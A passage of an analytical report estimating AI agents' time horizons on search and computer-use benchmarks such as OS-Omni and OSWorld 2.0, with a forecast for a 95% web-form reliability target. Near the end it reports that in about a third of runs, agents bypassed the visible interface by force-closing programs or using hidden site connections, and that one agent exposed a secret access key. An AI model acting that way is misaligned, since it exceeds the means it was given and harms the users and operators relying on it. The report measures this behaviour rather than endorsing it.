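| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.4% | – | 78.7% |

Search and computer use may have had different horizons even though the scores in the two single-agent columns are similar. Converting a BrowseComp score to a horizon requires knowing how long its questions take people, and the result depends almost entirely on that time. With a β of 0.6, Opus 4.8's 84.3% would mean a horizon of 70 minutes if a typical question takes a person ten minutes, and 14 hours if it takes two hours.

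Human time may also be a poor measure of difficulty for hard search questions. One person might try a lucky phrase and find the answer in five minutes, while another searches all afternoon and gives up. An average of successful attempts would leave out the second person's time.

Searching the web is probably more like coding than operating websites is. When searching or coding, an agent can work mostly in text, try again after a mistake and often check a candidate answer against the question. But no study has measured whether horizons for search and coding grow at the same rate, so a forecast for a research agent would still need human completion times and scores from several generations of models.

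Mistakes made on a website are harder to undo. In *OS-Omni*, Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that submitted the same bank transfer twice, and a second that made five confirmed travel bookings but duplicated one and left out another. These agents used simulated sites. On real sites, retrying until an attempt works could make the damage worse.

### The same models on six platforms

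OS-Omni (November 2026) tests whether skill at computer use carries over from one system to another. Its first release has 48 tasks on each of Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web, and 12 tasks that combine a desktop and a phone. More than half of the 300 tasks use simulated services, such as shopping, banking and travel. Agents see only screenshots, and a program checks the final state.

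| Platform | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% | 95.8% |
| Web | 76.9% | 70.8% | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| Android | 72.6% | 81.3% | 77.1% | 66.7% |
| Windows | 78.4% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 39.6% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 18.8% |
| Desktop with phone | 83.3% | 83.3% | 58.3% | 50.0% |

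Success rates were similar across the seven rows for people but varied for the models. On average, people completed 77.3% of tasks and Opus 5.5, the best model, completed 68.5%.

Shen and colleagues describe the tasks as long, which is true of the number of steps. People needed 67.5 steps on average, compared with 15 for the original OSWorld. But the tasks took people only 201 seconds, less than twice the 112 seconds for OSWorld. They are short by METR's definition, though they involve many quick actions. Agents that look at a new screenshot after every action may find them harder than other tasks that take people the same time.

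If we use the average time for every platform and a β of 0.53, Opus 5.5 has a horizon of about 34 minutes on Linux and two minutes on iOS. On the web, Opus 5.5 has a horizon of 11 minutes and GPT-6 Astra has one of 43. These numbers are rough because each platform has only 48 tasks, and people may have needed more time on some platforms than on others. But a 15-fold difference between Linux and iOS for one model is too large to dismiss, so a single computer-use horizon could badly mislead someone whose agent has to work on an iPhone.

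Differences in how easily developers can train agents on each system may explain why agents beat people on one desktop system but trail them by more than 25 points on another. The original OSWorld ran on Linux, so developers have had years to train and test agents there. The macOS and iOS tasks require Apple hardware, which makes large-scale practice harder. Shen and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

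### Catch-up or a lasting gap

By early 2026, computer use apparently had not begun to catch up with coding. Opus 4.6 had a software horizon of about 12 hours, 90 times its 8-minute horizon on OSWorld. Even at the lower end of METR's interval, 5.3 hours, the software horizon was 40 times as long, about the same ratio as in March 2025.

The gap also looks stable up to June 2026 when measured in years. Software agents passed a 17-minute horizon during 2024, between Claude 3 Opus (6.4 minutes) and o1 (39 minutes). Opus 4.8 reached 17 minutes in computer use about two years later, the same lag that METR estimated in 2025.

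Short tasks can no longer show whether the gap is closing. People complete about 72% of the original OSWorld tasks, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) had one system at 90.2% by August, with Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%. Scores this high leave little room for further gains. The newer evidence has to come from longer tasks, where scores have risen quickly. These are results for OSWorld 2.0 from Snorkel AI, a research partner of the benchmark, and from Steel.dev, a site that collects agents' scores:

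| Model | Complete | Partial credit | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Researchers' own run, June release |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI's run |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Second entry on Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta's run, August release |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic's run, with modified tasks and grading |
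| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | OpenAI's run on the offline tasks only |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 69.2% | Google's run on the offline tasks only, best of three |

With a β of 0.53 and the same median length, the two entries for Opus 5 correspond to horizons of 35 and 71 minutes. If the horizon doubled every four months from March 2025, it would reach 45 minutes in September 2026. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach 12 minutes. Progress on long computer-use tasks has therefore kept up with the faster forecast and may have beaten it.

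The gap in level may also have narrowed. METR's figure for public models in November 2026 was 27 hours on software, 23 to 46 times as long as the horizons for Opus 5. In early 2025 the ratio was 40 to 100. But METR measured the 27 hours on a harder set of tasks, so the ratio might have been larger on the older set.

The computer-use scores are not strictly comparable either. A revision in August changed some tasks and their grading, and several companies ran only part of the benchmark. The *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists the same effort setting and tool use for both Opus 5 entries, but their scores differ by 13 points. It also lists Muse Spark 1.3 at 39.3%, seven points above Meta's own figure. These differences are as large as a typical improvement from one model to the next.

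Web and computer-use agents are most likely catching up slowly, at least on Linux desktops and ordinary websites. The case for a lasting gap is stronger on macOS and iOS, where newer models still fail about half or more of the tasks that take people a few minutes. If agents' main problem is now keeping track of a changing situation, progress could also stall on long workflows while scores on short ones become nearly perfect. Opus 5's results make that less likely, because success on long workflows rose from one task in five to between a third and almost half.

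### A 95% target for a web form

Suppose a company wants an agent to fill in web forms that take an employee five minutes, and needs it to succeed 95% of the time. A 95% success rate is 2.94 log-odds. An agent with horizon *h* reaches it on tasks of length

$$t_{95} = h \cdot 2^{-2.94/\beta}$$

Opus 4.8 has a horizon of 17 minutes and a β of 0.53, which gives a *t*₉₅ of 22 seconds. To reach 95% on the five-minute form, a model with the same slope would need a horizon of almost four hours, or 3.8 more doublings. At 4.9 months per doubling, that would take about 19 months from June 2026, until the end of 2027.

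The answer changes a lot with β. The next table keeps the horizon at 17 minutes and compares two ways to project it. One assumes the horizon doubles every 4.9 months whatever β is. The other uses the improvement on two-minute tasks, from 50% in March 2025 to 83.5% in June 2026, a gain of 1.3 log-odds a year.

| β | 95% horizon, June 2026 | Success on the five-minute form, June 2026 | Months to 95%, by doubling time | Months to 95%, by log-odds gained |
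|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 second | 63% | 39 | 22 |
| 0.53 | 22 seconds | 72% | 19 | 19 |
| 0.6 (software average) | 34 seconds | 74% | 15 | 17 |
| 1.2 | 3 minutes | 89% | 3 | 8 |

All four agents have the same horizon, but with a fixed doubling time the wait ranges from three months to more than three years. With a fixed gain in log-odds, the range is eight to 22 months. The second method is safer because it starts from an observable change in success rates, and β affects only the starting point. It still assumes that success on five-minute forms rises as fast as success on OSWorld's two-minute tasks.

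Agents have already passed the target on some web tasks. Opus 4.6 completed 44 of the 45 easy tasks in Odysseys, such as finding a recipe, checking whether a shop has a pot in a certain color and finding a repair video. These tasks mostly involve looking things up, and because there are so few of them, the true success rate could be as low as 88%. Even so, the result shows that the type of task can matter more than the forecast's doubling time.

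Other tasks may never reach 95% by gradual improvement. If one form in ten contains an obstacle the agent never gets past, such as a pop-up that moves before each click, the agent's success rate can't exceed 90% no matter how long its horizon grows. The company would have to fix that obstacle or send those forms to a person.

The company also has to decide what counts as success. OSWorld 2.0 checks for harmful side effects separately from task scores. In one case, an agent published a project as requested but exposed a secret access key in its files. In about a third of the runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the agent bypassed the visible interface, for example by forcing a program to close or by using a hidden connection to the site. A company that counts such runs as failures would measure a lower success rate and wait longer for agents to reach 95%.

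Once a suitable agent exists, a direct test is better than any of these forecasts. If the agent fills in 59 randomly chosen forms without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the agent's success rate is at least 95%. Someone has to check those forms carefully. The automated judge in Odysseys agreed with human reviewers on whether a task was complete in 92.6% of cases, so its errors could be more common than the failures the company wants to detect.
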